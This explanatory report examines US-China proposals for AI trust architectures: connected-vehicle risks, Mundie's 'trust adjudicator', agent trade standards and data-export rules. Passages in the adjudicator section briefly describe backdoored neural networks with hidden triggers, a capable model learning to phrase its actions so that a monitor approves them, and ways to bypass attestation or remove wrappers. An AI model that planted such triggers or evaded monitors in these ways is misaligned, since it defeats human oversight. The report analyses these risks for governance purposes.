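# Trust architectures for AI between the United States and China: shared verification, data governance and trade

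## What problem is a trust architecture for AI meant to solve?

A trust architecture for AI is a set of rules, technical checks and institutions that would let rival states rely on each other's AI systems without relying on each other's good faith. The proposals mostly concern the United States and China, which lead the world in building AI and trade heavily with each other. They respond to worries about everyday goods, such as cars and apps, that contain AI and stay in contact with a maker in the rival country, and about the most powerful AI models, which could do great harm whether or not they are exported.

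In *The one danger that should unite the US and China* (2025), the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman predicts that AI will be built into watches, toasters, cars and pacemakers, and that each of them will collect data and send it somewhere in order to work better. *Create a global architecture of trust, governance over AI* (2025), the Oman Observer's reprint of his column from that March, calls this "the TikTok problem on steroids". President Trump's August 2020 order on TikTok, the video app with a Chinese parent company, had already objected that the app captured its users' locations and their browsing and search activity. Once every product works like this, each country has the same reason to refuse most of what the other makes. Friedman told a group of economists in Beijing that he had dreamed of the year 2030, when America could sell China only soybeans and China could sell America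 only soy sauce.

Friedman's best example is a hip replacement. Suppose the most highly rated one in the world is Chinese and contains Chinese-designed AI that learns how the patient moves and adjusts the joint in real time. Friedman would refuse it unless the United States and China had first agreed to build a common ethical architecture into every AI device. The example works because the patient can't get the benefit without the risk. The smart hip is better than a plain one because it collects data about the patient's body and changes its own behaviour, and those are the two things a patient would worry about.

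Friedman developed the argument with Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft. Mundie's proposed remedy is a "trust adjudicator", software that would judge each action of an AI system before the system carries it out. According to the Internet Society's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026), their framework had become part of a Stanford research initiative by January 2026.

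The first half of the argument is hard to dispute: a maker that can read and change a product after the sale has power over the buyer. The step from there to soybeans is weaker, because it assumes that buyers must either trust a product fully or refuse it. Oslo's bus operator, discussed below, found a worrying connection in its Chinese buses and responded with firewalls and stricter purchasing rules. The soybean trade also has its own politics. *China has quietly got Trump by the soybeans* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi left soybeans out when they cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods on each side in 2026.

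### Four channels of risk in one car

A Chinese electric car on an American road raises the same questions of trust as an American car in Shanghai. In either car, small computers run the brakes, locks, battery and airbags, and exchange messages over an internal network. A telematics control unit links that network to the outside world by mobile signal, and the maker uses the link to run diagnostics and send new software.

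Data leaves the car through this unit. *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), the US Bureau of Industry and Security rule that restricts Chinese and Russian connectivity and self-driving systems in American cars, describes how the unit collects readings from satellite positioning, motion sensors and the battery and transmits them by radio. In some cars it also sends data from cameras that recognise the driver's face and microphones that pick up voice commands. A buyer's government would need to know what the sensors record, what leaves the car, where it goes and who can read it there. Encryption keeps thieves from reading the data, but the maker can hold the key. An inspector who taps the line can then see how much data leaves and which address it goes to, but not what it contains.

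A car can influence its users, though less than an app can. Its screen ranks routes and charging stations, and a voice assistant may answer questions about the news. Any single answer can have an innocent explanation, so a slant can be detected only across many users and questions. The government would need to know what the designers set the system to favour, whether it treats users differently by country, and who can change the settings. The Bureau did not include influence among the risks in its car rule, which named only data theft and remote manipulation.

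A carmaker can control a car remotely through over-the-air updates, which are new software sent by mobile network. Typically the maker signs the file with a secret cryptographic key, and the car installs it if the signature matches. The signature proves who sent the software, but not what it does. The Bureau gives the example of an update to a self-driving system that makes the car open a door while it is moving.

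*We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, by Oslo's public transport operator Ruter, shows how far such a link can reach in practice. Ruter tested two buses in an isolated space inside a mountain. The three-year-old Dutch bus, a VDL, could not update itself over the air. The new Chinese bus, a Yutong, could, and its maker could reach the control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus. The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not transmit video.

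Yutong disputes this. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says that remote control is technically impossible, and that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. Engineers can establish what the link can reach by examining the bus. It is harder to know from Oslo whether Yutong always asks before updating, so Ruter chose not to depend on that. It is installing a mechanism that delays incoming signals so that its staff can look at an update before the bus receives it. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, states the finding somewhat more strongly than Ruter did, writing that the access lets Yutong disable the buses "at will" where Ruter had written "in theory".

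A second test, in Australia, shows a good deal about what a person with a carmaker's access could do, but very little about how easily a stranger could get that access. For Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026), a security firm set out to simulate the remote access that a carmaker already has and show how somebody could abuse it. The testers needed physical access to a BYD pickup to install their software on its main screen unit, but could then control the software remotely. To switch off the lights and run the wipers, they wired a small computer into the car's internal network, where it imitated a compromised control unit. BYD emphasized the wiring in its reply, as the headline of Carscoops' *BYD Says ‘Hacker’ Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026) shows. The car's internal barriers also kept the testers away from the cameras.

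*BYD Australia Answers Four Corners Shark 6 Hacking Claims* (Zurvas, 2026) reports that BYD has promised to fix the flaw in the screen unit through an over-the-air update. A government that blocks updates also blocks repairs like this one. It would want to know who holds the signing key, which parts of the car an update can reach, and whether anybody in its own country can delay, inspect or refuse an update.

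Hidden behaviour is the hardest channel to explain because it depends on how AI differs from older software. A conventional program is a list of instructions that a person can read. A modern driving system can include a neural network, which combines sensor readings with a very large set of learned numbers, called model weights, to produce a steering or braking command. A computer set these weights during training by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fitted the training examples. As the Bureau points out, no single line of code dictates how such a system responds to a given scenario.

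That leaves room for tampering. Someone who plants doctored examples in the training data can produce a network that drives normally until a rare pattern appears on, say, a road sign, and then misreads the road. Test drives would almost never include the pattern. A patch of ten by ten black or white squares can take 2^100 forms, more than 10^30, which is far too many to test. The buyer's government would need to know who trained the model and on what data, whether the car uses the tested weights, and whether any test can find behaviour that its author wanted to hide.

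All this knowledge also becomes outdated, because an update can replace the weights overnight and people find new flaws in old code. Fortify Labs raise this objection to a cybersecurity star rating for cars. They argue that crash protection stays the same after a car leaves the factory, while a car that earns a good security rating today may prove vulnerable tomorrow. A car's security also depends on software outside it. More than a third of the software vulnerabilities in connected cars come from outside apps, websites and cloud services, according to McRae (2026), in *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers*.

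Both tests concern what a maker could do, and there is much less evidence that Chinese makers have done it. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Electric Vehicles Pose Growing Espionage Threat To US Military Bases Overseas* (2026) lists restrictions on BYD cars at Kadena Air Base in Japan but concedes that transmission of sensitive information to Beijing remains unproven. The Bureau calls many of the risks it cites "forward-looking". One commenter on the draft rule objected that the threats were hypothetical and that Chinese companies had good reason not to exploit such weaknesses, since doing so could start a conflict. The Bureau answered that the strategic benefit might outweigh the harm. Peacetime conduct can't show which of them is right, because a state that planned to use its access only once, in a crisis, would leave it unused until then.

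### Trust, verification and ownership

Trust, in the ordinary sense, is what a buyer relies on when checking is impossible or too expensive. Verification means gathering evidence that another party is keeping a specific commitment, one precise enough to test. For example, Ruter could test the commitment "No video leaves this bus" by looking for a connection between the cameras and the internet. But nobody can test "This AI serves human well-being" until the parties agree on what would count as a breach.

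Governments also use a shortcut, assurance by ownership, in which they check who controls the company instead of examining the product. The American car rule relies heavily on it. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the rule bars manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control from selling cars in the United States with the covered connectivity or self-driving systems, even if the hardware and software came from elsewhere. Trump's 2020 demand that TikTok's parent sell the app to a non-Chinese company followed the same logic.

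The case for the shortcut of checking ownership rests on Chinese law. The Bureau cites national security, intelligence and counter-espionage statutes that can compel companies to assist the state, and says that Beijing in many cases forbids them to disclose the request. Makers must also report software flaws to the authorities before patching them. If the Bureau is right, a Chinese carmaker's honesty offers little protection, and passing an inspection gives little assurance that a car will still be safe months later. Ownership is also much easier to check than a neural network.

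But ownership is a poor guide to flaws that outsiders might exploit. Fortify Labs extends its warning to American, European and other Asian manufacturers. Ownership tests also can't support trade in both directions, because each country's test would by definition exclude every firm from the other. If the two governments used no other test, they would end up with roughly the nightmare Friedman describes, at least for connected goods. This is the best argument for working on verification even where it is difficult.

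### Products and frontier models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can write software and carry out research. Training one takes an enormous amount of compute, measured in arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for language models is about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs around 6 × 10^24 operations, enough to occupy several thousand specialised chips for about a month. The trained weights fit in a file on a single drive, and anyone who copies the file can run and alter the model without repeating the training.

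Friedman also fears "super-empowered" criminals and terrorists, and machines that pursue goals of their own. Mundie compares the spread of AI to handing out nuclear weapons on street corners. The American and Chinese governments each fear that the other will get to the strongest systems first. Friedman wants one architecture to cover these dangers as well as the hip and the car, but they are different kinds of problem.

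A government worried about a foreign car can take it apart, cut its antenna or ban it. A frontier model, however, can stay in the rival's data centre, where foreign inspectors have no right of entry. The government is left uncertain about how capable the model is, what its owners intend and who might steal it.

Solving one problem can leave the other untouched. If every Chinese car in America passed a perfect inspection and sent no data home, a Chinese laboratory could still train a model that finds weaknesses in power grids, and so could an American one. If both countries agreed to cap the compute used to train any new model, and could verify each other's compliance, a car's steering network might need far less compute than the cap allows, and the car could still transmit its owner's movements. An import ban is the clearest example, since it removes the banned product from the buyer's roads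 but does nothing about the rival's data centres. The problems do overlap when a product sends queries to a frontier model on the maker's servers, as a car's voice assistant might. Even then, knowing where the answers come from doesn't establish what else the model can do.

### What each government fears

Washington fears Chinese access and influence. The Bureau says that China has already placed malware in American critical infrastructure networks, and it sees the growth of Chinese carmakers as adding to this risk, because more of their vehicles on the road would give China more ways in. *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), written from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a general American suspicion of China as a rival system that underlies the concerns about particular products.

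China, in turn, sees a danger from the United States. Xiao writes that the American-led AI framework is widely seen in China as an exclusive club of rules and alliances, justified as security but meant for containment. Some evidence supports this view. Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. According to McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, some American strategists, several of them close to Trump, favour a sharp or even complete break with the Chinese economy. McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, opposes such a break, which he estimates would cost more than $1 trillion in lost American sales over a decade, and argues for selective decoupling. China also has grounds to fear surveillance, since Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how the National Security Agency collected foreigners' data from American internet companies. American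 suppliers that deliver software through updates could also withhold it, so a Chinese hospital or factory that relies on American AI has to consider that it might lose the service.

Both countries have reason to distrust each other. In *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe*, a later New York Times column, Mundie observes that they have for years planted malware in each other's systems and stolen information from each other. He also takes part in a dialogue between American and Chinese experts, and his impression is that the Chinese are often more worried about AI's downsides than many people in American industry or government. That is one participant's view, but it counts against the assumption that only Washington would want safeguards.

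The two governments may also disagree about whether trust or rules should come first. Xiao argues that in Western security thinking, rules and transparency can gradually produce trust, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a condition for starting to cooperate. On the Chinese view, building joint institutions in a sensitive field amid deep distrust often carries more risk than benefit. A trust architecture fits the Western view because it starts with rules and expects confidence to follow. Xiao considers "strategic mutual trust" on AI unrealistic for now and proposes narrower steps, such as exchanging information about AI accidents, agreeing on baseline safety principles for high-risk uses and keeping a line open in a crisis. Those steps might lower the odds of a disaster with advanced AI, but they would not help a city such as Oslo decide what to do about a bus.

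## Could the two countries build one set of rules into every AI system?

Mundie wants the United States and China to develop one layer of software together, a "trust adjudicator", and put it inside every AI system they build. It would apply to both Oslo's bus and a frontier model, and would cover actions that people start and actions that the machine starts itself. Friedman set out the plan in his 2025 column, where he conceded that it may be impossible.

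### What Mundie proposes

The plan starts from the claim that only AI can regulate AI. Automated systems act too fast, and in too many places, for officials to approve each step. Friedman thinks twentieth-century institutions could not govern a fleet of autonomous drones. People would still write the rules that the software applies.

The adjudicator would begin with written national law. Every major economy already outlaws theft, fraud, murder and identity theft, and neither country would have to adopt the other's statutes. Where no written law covered an action, the adjudicator would turn to doxa, an ancient Greek term for a community's shared beliefs. Friedman's examples include honesty, fairness and respect for human life, and he treats them as universal. Mundie (2025), in *An Interview with Craig Mundie*, had listed natural law as a separate layer and used doxa to mean cultural norms.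 The designers' choice between these meanings matters because each country could supply its own cultural norms independently, whereas a universal code needs one text that both governments accept.

Three working groups would negotiate all this, as American and Soviet officials negotiated nuclear arms control. A technical group would work out how to run the same trust check across different models and platforms. A legal group would draft rules for countries to adopt at home and between themselves. A diplomatic group would bring in other states and plan protection against those that refused to join. Any country that wanted to trade with this zone of trusted AI, or connect to its systems, would have to make its own systems comply.

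The arms-control model fits AI awkwardly because, as Friedman himself points out, governments owned the nuclear weapons they bargained over, while private companies build most AI and answer to shareholders. The trade condition might make up for some of this, since a company that wants to sell in both countries has a commercial reason to comply. In *Co-Evolution with AI*, Mundie and Faggella also discuss how firms working across borders could develop governance first, with regulators following later. But the trade condition amounts to a ban on whatever fails it, and Mundie himself warns in an interview with Starling Insights that countries whose only response to distrusted technology is a ban are on a path to autarky.

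*Craig Mundie and Tom Friedman on global AI governance* describes the software more concretely, in a passage that MacFie transcribed and that is apparently Mundie's. In this passage, the adjudicator is a wrapper around an existing AI model. It receives the model's inputs and attempted outputs, and signs the outputs it permits. The rules are kept in a "giant curated wiki", in which each country's chosen representatives fill in a page. Countries don't have to negotiate over one another's pages. They expect only that an AI system operating in their "virtual sovereign environment" will apply their rules.

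By May 2026 Friedman was asking for much less. His column that month in The New York Times calls on the two governments to work with seven AI companies, including Anthropic and ByteDance, against cyberattacks by small groups using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He doesn't mention the adjudicator. Mundie argues in the column that Washington and Beijing have deterred each other from attacking power grids, because each could retaliate, and that the new attackers threaten both. He urges cooperation "if only on this narrow issue". He evidently thinks the two countries could begin without the larger plan, though he may not have given it up.

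### The 200 fables

Mundie has reported one experiment in support of teaching machines doxa. He and a few colleagues trained a large language model on 200 fables from two countries to give it a basic capacity for moral reasoning. Friedman compares this to raising a child who knows nothing about legal codes. He writes that the experiment was small and that Mundie found it promising, but he doesn't name the countries or the model, or say how the answers were scored.

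At best, such a test could show that a model can draw a moral from stories and apply it to a new case. Even that would require testing the same model before the training, because the internet text used to train language models probably already includes many fables. A model that gives good answers about honesty may still act differently when it has a task to finish.

The experiment is even weaker evidence on whether the two countries share a morality that software could enforce. Friedman's example of a useful fable is the young George Washington confessing that he cut down his father's cherry tree. In the *Analects* of Confucius, a governor praises a man who testified that his father had stolen a sheep. Confucius replies that among his people a father covers up for his son and a son for his father, and that this is what uprightness means. Americans value family loyalty too, and their courts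 often excuse one spouse from testifying against the other. People in both countries value both honesty and family loyalty, but they may disagree about which should give way. A more informative experiment would train one model on each country's stories, give both models the same dilemmas and count how often their answers differed.

### A police request for a car's movements

To see how the adjudicator would handle a conflict of laws, suppose the owner of a Chinese-made car drives it in Chicago. Police in Shanghai suspect the owner of fraud and ask the carmaker for a month of the car's location history. Chinese law can compel the company to help, as the Bureau of Industry and Security stressed in its car rule. But Chinese police have no authority in Illinois, and American police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of a phone's movements, under a 2018 Supreme Court ruling. Suppose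 also that the American page of the wiki extends the warrant requirement to cars and to requests from abroad.

The maker forwards the request to the car, where an AI system assembles a file of coordinates to send. The adjudicator in the car now has the request as an input and the file as an attempted output. It determines that the car is in Illinois, looks up the American page and finds the warrant rule. No American warrant came with the request, so the adjudicator does not sign the file. If the car's transmitter accepts only signed files, the data stays in the car.

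Doxa plays no part here because a written rule decides the case. If the American page did not mention foreign police, the adjudicator would have to weigh the owner's privacy against the fraud victims' interests, with fairness counting on both sides. If the police claimed that the owner had kidnapped a child, respect for human life would favour sending the file, but the adjudicator would have no obvious way to check the claim.

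Now suppose the car had already sent the same coordinates to Shanghai, a day at a time, as the American page allowed, so that the maker could diagnose battery faults. The police ask for the copy on the maker's server. Because the server is in China, its adjudicator applies the Chinese page and signs. The police now have the record that the American rule was supposed to keep from them, even though both adjudicators worked correctly.

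The United States could forbid the daily upload, but that would end the diagnostic service. It could instead attach a condition to the data that no server anywhere may release it to police without an American warrant. A server in China would then have to obey the American condition even when Chinese authorities ordered it to release the data. Beijing would have to agree to this in advance, and separate pages were meant to avoid that negotiation.

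Somebody therefore has to decide which page applies when both countries claim authority over the same action, but neither Friedman's column nor the passage about the wiki names anyone to do it. The legal working group could agree on a rule for each type of data and set up a panel for disputes. Mundie would give AI a large part of the job. In an interview with Thoman, in *AI Will Transform the World*, he says reconciling the rules of different societies is the kind of complex problem that AI excels at and humans do not. An AI system might well find a compromise that negotiators had missed, but it could not force either government to accept it.

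When everything happens in one country, it is clear whose rules apply, though the outcome may be unwelcome. A driver in Shanghai might ask an American car's voice assistant what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values", so the adjudicator would presumably block a frank answer that the same car would give in Chicago. Friedman wants every AI system to abide by the rules of its host country, so by his standard the adjudicator would have succeeded, but an American company would also have installed a censor that checks every sentence. Mundie could reply that foreign companies in China must already obey Chinese content law, and that Beijing would never sign an agreement that exempted them.

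### Objections and possible repairs

Legislators don't write statutes as instructions for a machine. Theft, roughly, means taking something without the owner's consent and intending to keep it. Software that blocks theft has to determine who owns the item, what the owner agreed to and what the taker intends. Words such as "reasonable" leave the judgement to a court, which hears both sides after the event. The adjudicator would have to rule before the event, using whatever data its sensors and other inputs supplied.

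There is some evidence that AI can handle the legal reasoning. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) tested an AI arbitrator on 100 hypothetical scenarios and found no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and only two ungrounded sources. But they were testing their own product, and the hypothetical disputes came with the facts supplied, whereas an adjudicator in a car would have to establish them. In *Courtney Cox on AI in Adjudication* (Frazier and Cox, 2026), Cox argues that human judges, too, are often unsure what they ought to do and struggle to explain their decisions. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law shaped by artificial systems can keep the legitimacy of law made by people. Greater accuracy would not resolve that question, and a driver whose car refuses an instruction will want to be able to appeal to a person.

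Checking every action would also produce errors and delays. If adjudicators reviewed a billion actions a day with 99.99% accuracy, they would still make 100,000 mistakes a day. A car on a motorway covers about 30 metres a second, so a check lasting a tenth of a second would let it travel another three metres before the brakes came on. It would be more sensible to check only selected actions, such as software updates, payments and outgoing data, against short, precise rules. That looks feasible, and Ruter's plan to hold back updates to its buses until staff can look at them is a manual version of it. But such checks would fall far short of judging the ethics of everything a machine does.

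If only AI can regulate AI, something has to regulate the adjudicator too. An adjudicator that can interpret law and weigh moral principles would almost certainly contain a neural network, so each government could fear that the other had trained it to approve a forbidden action whenever a secret pattern appeared. Mundie told Thoman that he sees ways to build special AI systems to protect human civilisation from what other AI systems might choose to do. Such an adjudicator might be easier to test than a general model, since it only has to approve or refuse. But a more capable model could learn which descriptions of its actions win approval, and the adjudicator might have little besides those descriptions to judge by.

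Separate wiki pages only partly settle who writes the layer. Each government would control its own page, but all the pages would depend on the shared software that interprets them, and an update to that software could change the effect of every rule. The two countries could require a signature from each of them on every update, so that neither could change the software alone. But either country could then block urgent repairs. If Chinese engineers found a dangerous flaw during a trade dispute, American officials could delay the fix or suspect that it was an attack.

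Each side would also need to know that the installed copy is the agreed one. The usual tool is attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement about the software it is running. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in August 2026 in which the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini model on prompts that Google could not see. Hardware attestation helped keep the prompts from Google and the model weights from the auditors. However, the pilot could not verify everything, and the auditors still had to trust Google at certain points. Google was also cooperating, whereas a carmaker that wanted to cheat could install the correct adjudicator, let the chip attest to it accurately, and send data through a second modem that bypasses the adjudicator. Someone would have to take the car apart to find that modem.

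A common layer would also give both countries a common weakness. Anyone who stole the signing key could approve anything, and one flaw could expose hospitals, cars and power grids in both countries at once. Designers would have to choose whether machines stop or carry on unchecked when the adjudicator fails, and neither is safe for a car at speed. They could reduce the danger by having several teams write independent versions to one specification, so that a flaw in one version would not necessarily appear in the others. The two governments might not repair flaws quickly, even though both would be exposed. Mundie says that they have planted malware in each other's systems for years, and an intelligence agency that found a flaw in the other country's version might prefer to keep it secret.

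Open-weight models are the hardest case. Their developers publish the weights, so a user can run the model on a private computer and delete the wrapper. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the approach to open-source models among the issues the two governments still need to settle for their AI talks. Building the moral training into the weights would not solve the problem, because anyone who has the weights can retrain them. A better approach is to enforce the rules in the outside systems that a model connects to. Banks, app stores and mobile networks could refuse any output without a valid signature. That could work for a shopping agent or a car, which are of little use without a connection. It would not stop someone from asking a private model how to poison a region's seeds, one of the dangers Friedman hoped the architecture would prevent.

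### Pentland's standards for trade and finance

Alex "Sandy" Pentland, a computer scientist at Stanford and MIT, describes a narrower project that avoids much of this trouble. In *Trusted AI*, Pentland (2026) wants common standards for the AI agents that are starting to buy, sell and pay on behalf of people and companies. He chose trade and finance because centuries of international practice have produced general agreement on how they should work. He thinks it is harder to settle how different cultures can align AI with human society, and leaves that question for later.

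In a Tokyo talk reported in Boston Global Forum's *Designing Trust into the Age of AI Agents* (2026), Pentland said that standards for AI agents must establish identity, permission and predictability. If an American garage's agent orders brake pads from a Chinese supplier's agent, the supplier needs to know which company the buying agent belongs to, which a digital certificate could prove. The supplier also needs to know that a person at the garage authorised the purchase, perhaps through a signed mandate to spend up to $5,000 before the end of June. Both the certificate and the mandate are specific enough to verify without anyone having to judge whether the purchase promotes human well-being.

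Predictability, meaning that the system does what people expect and stays within limits, is harder. Pentland worries that huge numbers of legal agents could cause bank runs, price wars over commodities or market collapses. Every agent in a bank run might have a valid certificate and its owner's permission to withdraw the money. Checking each agent separately would miss the danger, which comes from thousands of them withdrawing money in the same minute. Limits on the speed or volume of transactions might help, as trading halts do on stock exchanges, but regulators in both countries would have to coordinate them.

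Pentland says that he has joined academics from Stanford, Berkeley and MIT who are working out the details of a recent agreement between the United States and China to develop "interoperable architecture" for trade agents. The Boston Global Forum reports that in his Tokyo talk he cited an agreement on joint guidelines for safe trade, which sounds like a looser commitment. Pentland is the only source for the agreement on trade agents, and he gives neither its date nor its text. Official accounts of the 2026 summits describe other measures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit* reports that after the May meeting Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep AI models away from nonstate actors. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the September statements provide for a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November.

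The evidence is firmer that each country is working on its own standards. Ma (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, reports that Chinese authorities have approved eight technical guidance documents on connecting agents. They cover identity codes, how agents describe and find one another, and how they use outside tools. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and other organisations proposed extending such work internationally, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026). The non-binding proposal calls for common identification methods and communication rules. On the American side, Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* describes panellists who likened agent standards to TCP/IP and HTTPS, the protocols that let computers exchange data and browsers connect securely to websites. The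 two countries risk ending up with incompatible systems.

Companies lose sales when agents can't transact, so they have a reason to prevent that. Ant International, which grew out of the Chinese payments group Ant, has agreed with Visa and Mastercard to make their rival systems for agent payments work together. Vaughn (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard*, notes that the framework still lacks specifications, governance and a timetable. Even so, the agreement fits the sequence Mundie discussed with Faggella, in which companies start and regulators join later.

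The comparison with HTTPS also shows a limit of Pentland's standards. A website's certificate helps a customer confirm that she has reached her bank's site, but it is not evidence that the bank is honest. The standards would likewise let a car in Chicago confirm that a request for data came from its manufacturer in Shanghai, but they would not limit what the manufacturer did with the data afterwards.

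## Does storing data at home keep it from the other government?

In the Chicago example, police in Shanghai obtained a driver's movements because a copy was stored on a server in China. Data localisation, a requirement to store data about a country's people or activities inside that country, is meant to prevent this. China has required it since 2017 for companies that run critical infrastructure, and TikTok followed the same idea when it stored American users' data with the American company Oracle. But a foreign government may still be able to get the data if someone abroad can log in to the server or holds the encryption keys, or if that government can compel the company that runs the server.

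### One car's data in Ohio

Suppose the Chinese carmaker moves its American customers' data to a rented data centre in Ohio and sends no copy to China. Each night the car in Chicago encrypts its coordinates and sends them to Ohio. Software there decrypts them, compares them with the battery readings and stores everything in a database, encrypted again with a key the company controls.

An engineer in Shanghai still has to investigate battery faults, so the company gives her an account. She signs in, types the car's serial number and asks for a month of records. The server in Ohio checks that her account has permission, fetches the key, decrypts the records and sends them to her screen. If the police order the company to produce the driver's movements, she can run the same search and save the result while the database stays in Ohio.

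American officials could make the company close her account, but headquarters could then tell an employee in Ohio to run the search, or send the data centre a software update that copies new records to Shanghai. Officials could also require an American trustee to hold the key. That works well for backups, which the company only has to store, but less well for records that the company's software analyses. The software needs those records in readable form, and whoever writes it can make it send them elsewhere, so the trustee would also have to inspect the software.

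End-to-end encryption is stronger, since only the user's devices hold the key. A provider can't hand over content it can't decrypt, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains, although it can still hand over account details and connection records. A user who loses the device and the password may lose the data too. If the car's data were encrypted this way, the engineers could no longer read the battery records either.

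### The American rule on bulk data

The main American rule mostly restricts who can access data, rather than where it is stored. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) took effect on April 8, 2025 and created the Data Security Program. It limits deals that would give "countries of concern" access to sensitive data about Americans. TechTarget lists the six countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The limits also apply to "covered persons", who include companies based in those countries, companies at least half owned by them, and people who mainly live there. An American company may store its data in Singapore, but storing it in Ohio does not exempt the company from the limits if an engineer in Shanghai can access it.

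The rule bars American companies from selling or licensing bulk sensitive data to these buyers, and from giving them access to bulk genetic data or the human samples it comes from. If an American company sells sensitive data to a buyer in any other foreign country, the contract must forbid resale to a country of concern. The rule allows vendor, employment and investment agreements only if the American party meets security requirements. It exempts some ordinary business, including many financial and telecommunications services.

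"Bulk" has a numerical meaning for each kind of data, counted over the previous 12 months:

| Kind of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Related biological data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 people |
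| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

If a dataset mixes several kinds of data, the lowest relevant threshold applies. There is no minimum for location data from listed government sites, or for sensitive data that a seller markets as being about government personnel.

The rule still covers data that has been encrypted or stripped of names. *Closing the Front Door* (Licata, 2026) gives a good reason for this. In 2019, New York Times reporters analysed more than 50 billion supposedly anonymous location records from 12 million Americans and were able to follow a senior Defense Department official from the Pentagon to his home.

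The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sets the security requirements. A company must keep an inventory of the systems that hold the data, repair known flaws, require more than a password to log in, and keep records of access. It must also prevent covered persons from seeing the data in a readable form that they could link to individuals. It can do this by masking the data, encrypting it or blocking access, but if it relies on encryption, it must keep the keys out of countries of concern. The engineer in Shanghai could then study fault statistics for the whole fleet, but not one driver's journeys over a month. These requirements deal with logins and keys much more directly than a storage rule would.

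The rule's definition of data brokerage excludes cases where the recipient collects the data directly from the people concerned, which leaves a gap for AI-embedded products. For example, a Chinese kitchen device that sends readings from an American home straight to its maker doesn't clearly fall under the sales ban, because no one in America sold the data. The separate rule on connected cars fills part of this gap.

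Enforcement is currently the bigger weakness. According to Law360's *DOJ Poised to Pounce on Data Security Violators*, violators risk up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Licata, who helped run the program at the Justice Department and clearly wants it to survive, wrote in August 2026 that it had "largely remained inert" since the department published its guidance in April 2025, and urged the department to bring its first civil enforcement actions. The department had estimated that the program needed about $15 million a year, but the administration's budget request for 2027 includes nothing for it.

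Data brokers have made the kind of sales the program is meant to stop. In 2023, researchers at Duke University posed as international buyers and bought records on nearly 30,000 American service members for 12 to 32 cents each. Licata reports that 33 data brokers told California they had sold or shared data with "foreign actors" during 2025, a term that covers governments and companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Some of those sales may have come before the rule took effect in April. A storage requirement would not have prevented them, because a broker can keep the original records in America and sell copies.

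### China's rules on exporting data

China regulates data leaving the country, whatever its destination. Its Data Security Law, in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), sorts data by how much harm would follow if someone leaked, altered or destroyed it. Regions and ministries list the "important data" that receives special protection. "Core" data, which bears on national security or the lifelines of the economy, gets stricter treatment still. The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, requires operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that handle more than a certain volume of personal data, to store personal data in China.

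"Important data" is a vague category, and for some years a foreign company could hardly know whether it held any. The Cyberspace Administration of China eased this problem in March 2024. Its *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (translated by Hao, 2024) do not require a company to seek an assessment for important data unless the authorities have told the company that its data is important or published that designation.

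The same provisions set the current thresholds for personal data, based on the number of people whose data a company has exported since January 1 of that year. A company that exports ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people needs no special procedure. For 100,000 to 1 million people, it must sign a standard contract with the foreign recipient or obtain a certificate. For 1 million or more, it needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration, and approval lasts three years. Exporting sensitive data, such as medical records or a person's whereabouts, requires the contract or certificate even for one person, and the assessment for 10,000 or more. Important data require the assessment in any quantity, as do all exports of personal data by operators of critical infrastructure. Companies can skip these steps for personal data that they need to send abroad to fulfil a customer's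 contract, such as a hotel booking, or to manage their own staff.

Official Chinese guidance from 2022 treats remote access as an export. If an office in California can search a database in Shanghai, the company is exporting data even though the database stays in Shanghai. Regulators in both countries therefore apply their rules to remote access through an engineer's account.

The newest changes ease some requirements and would add others. Detailed rules for the certificate took effect in January 2026. Free-trade zones may list the data that still need a procedure and let all other data leave without one. China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026) reports that Shanghai expanded its scheme in May. Draft rules from August would require companies that handle personal data on a large scale to register and set up an oversight committee, according to China Briefing's *China Large-Scale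 PI Processors* (2026).

China enforces its data export rules. In July 2026, regulators in Shanghai announced a fine of 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, on the travel company Ctrip for exporting personal data without the required assessment. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) calls it the highest fine yet under these rules. It is well below the legal maximum for serious cases, which is 50 million yuan or 5% of a year's turnover. The regulators didn't say which data Ctrip had exported, so other companies can learn little from the case about which exports would break the rules.

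### Who can order the company to hand data over

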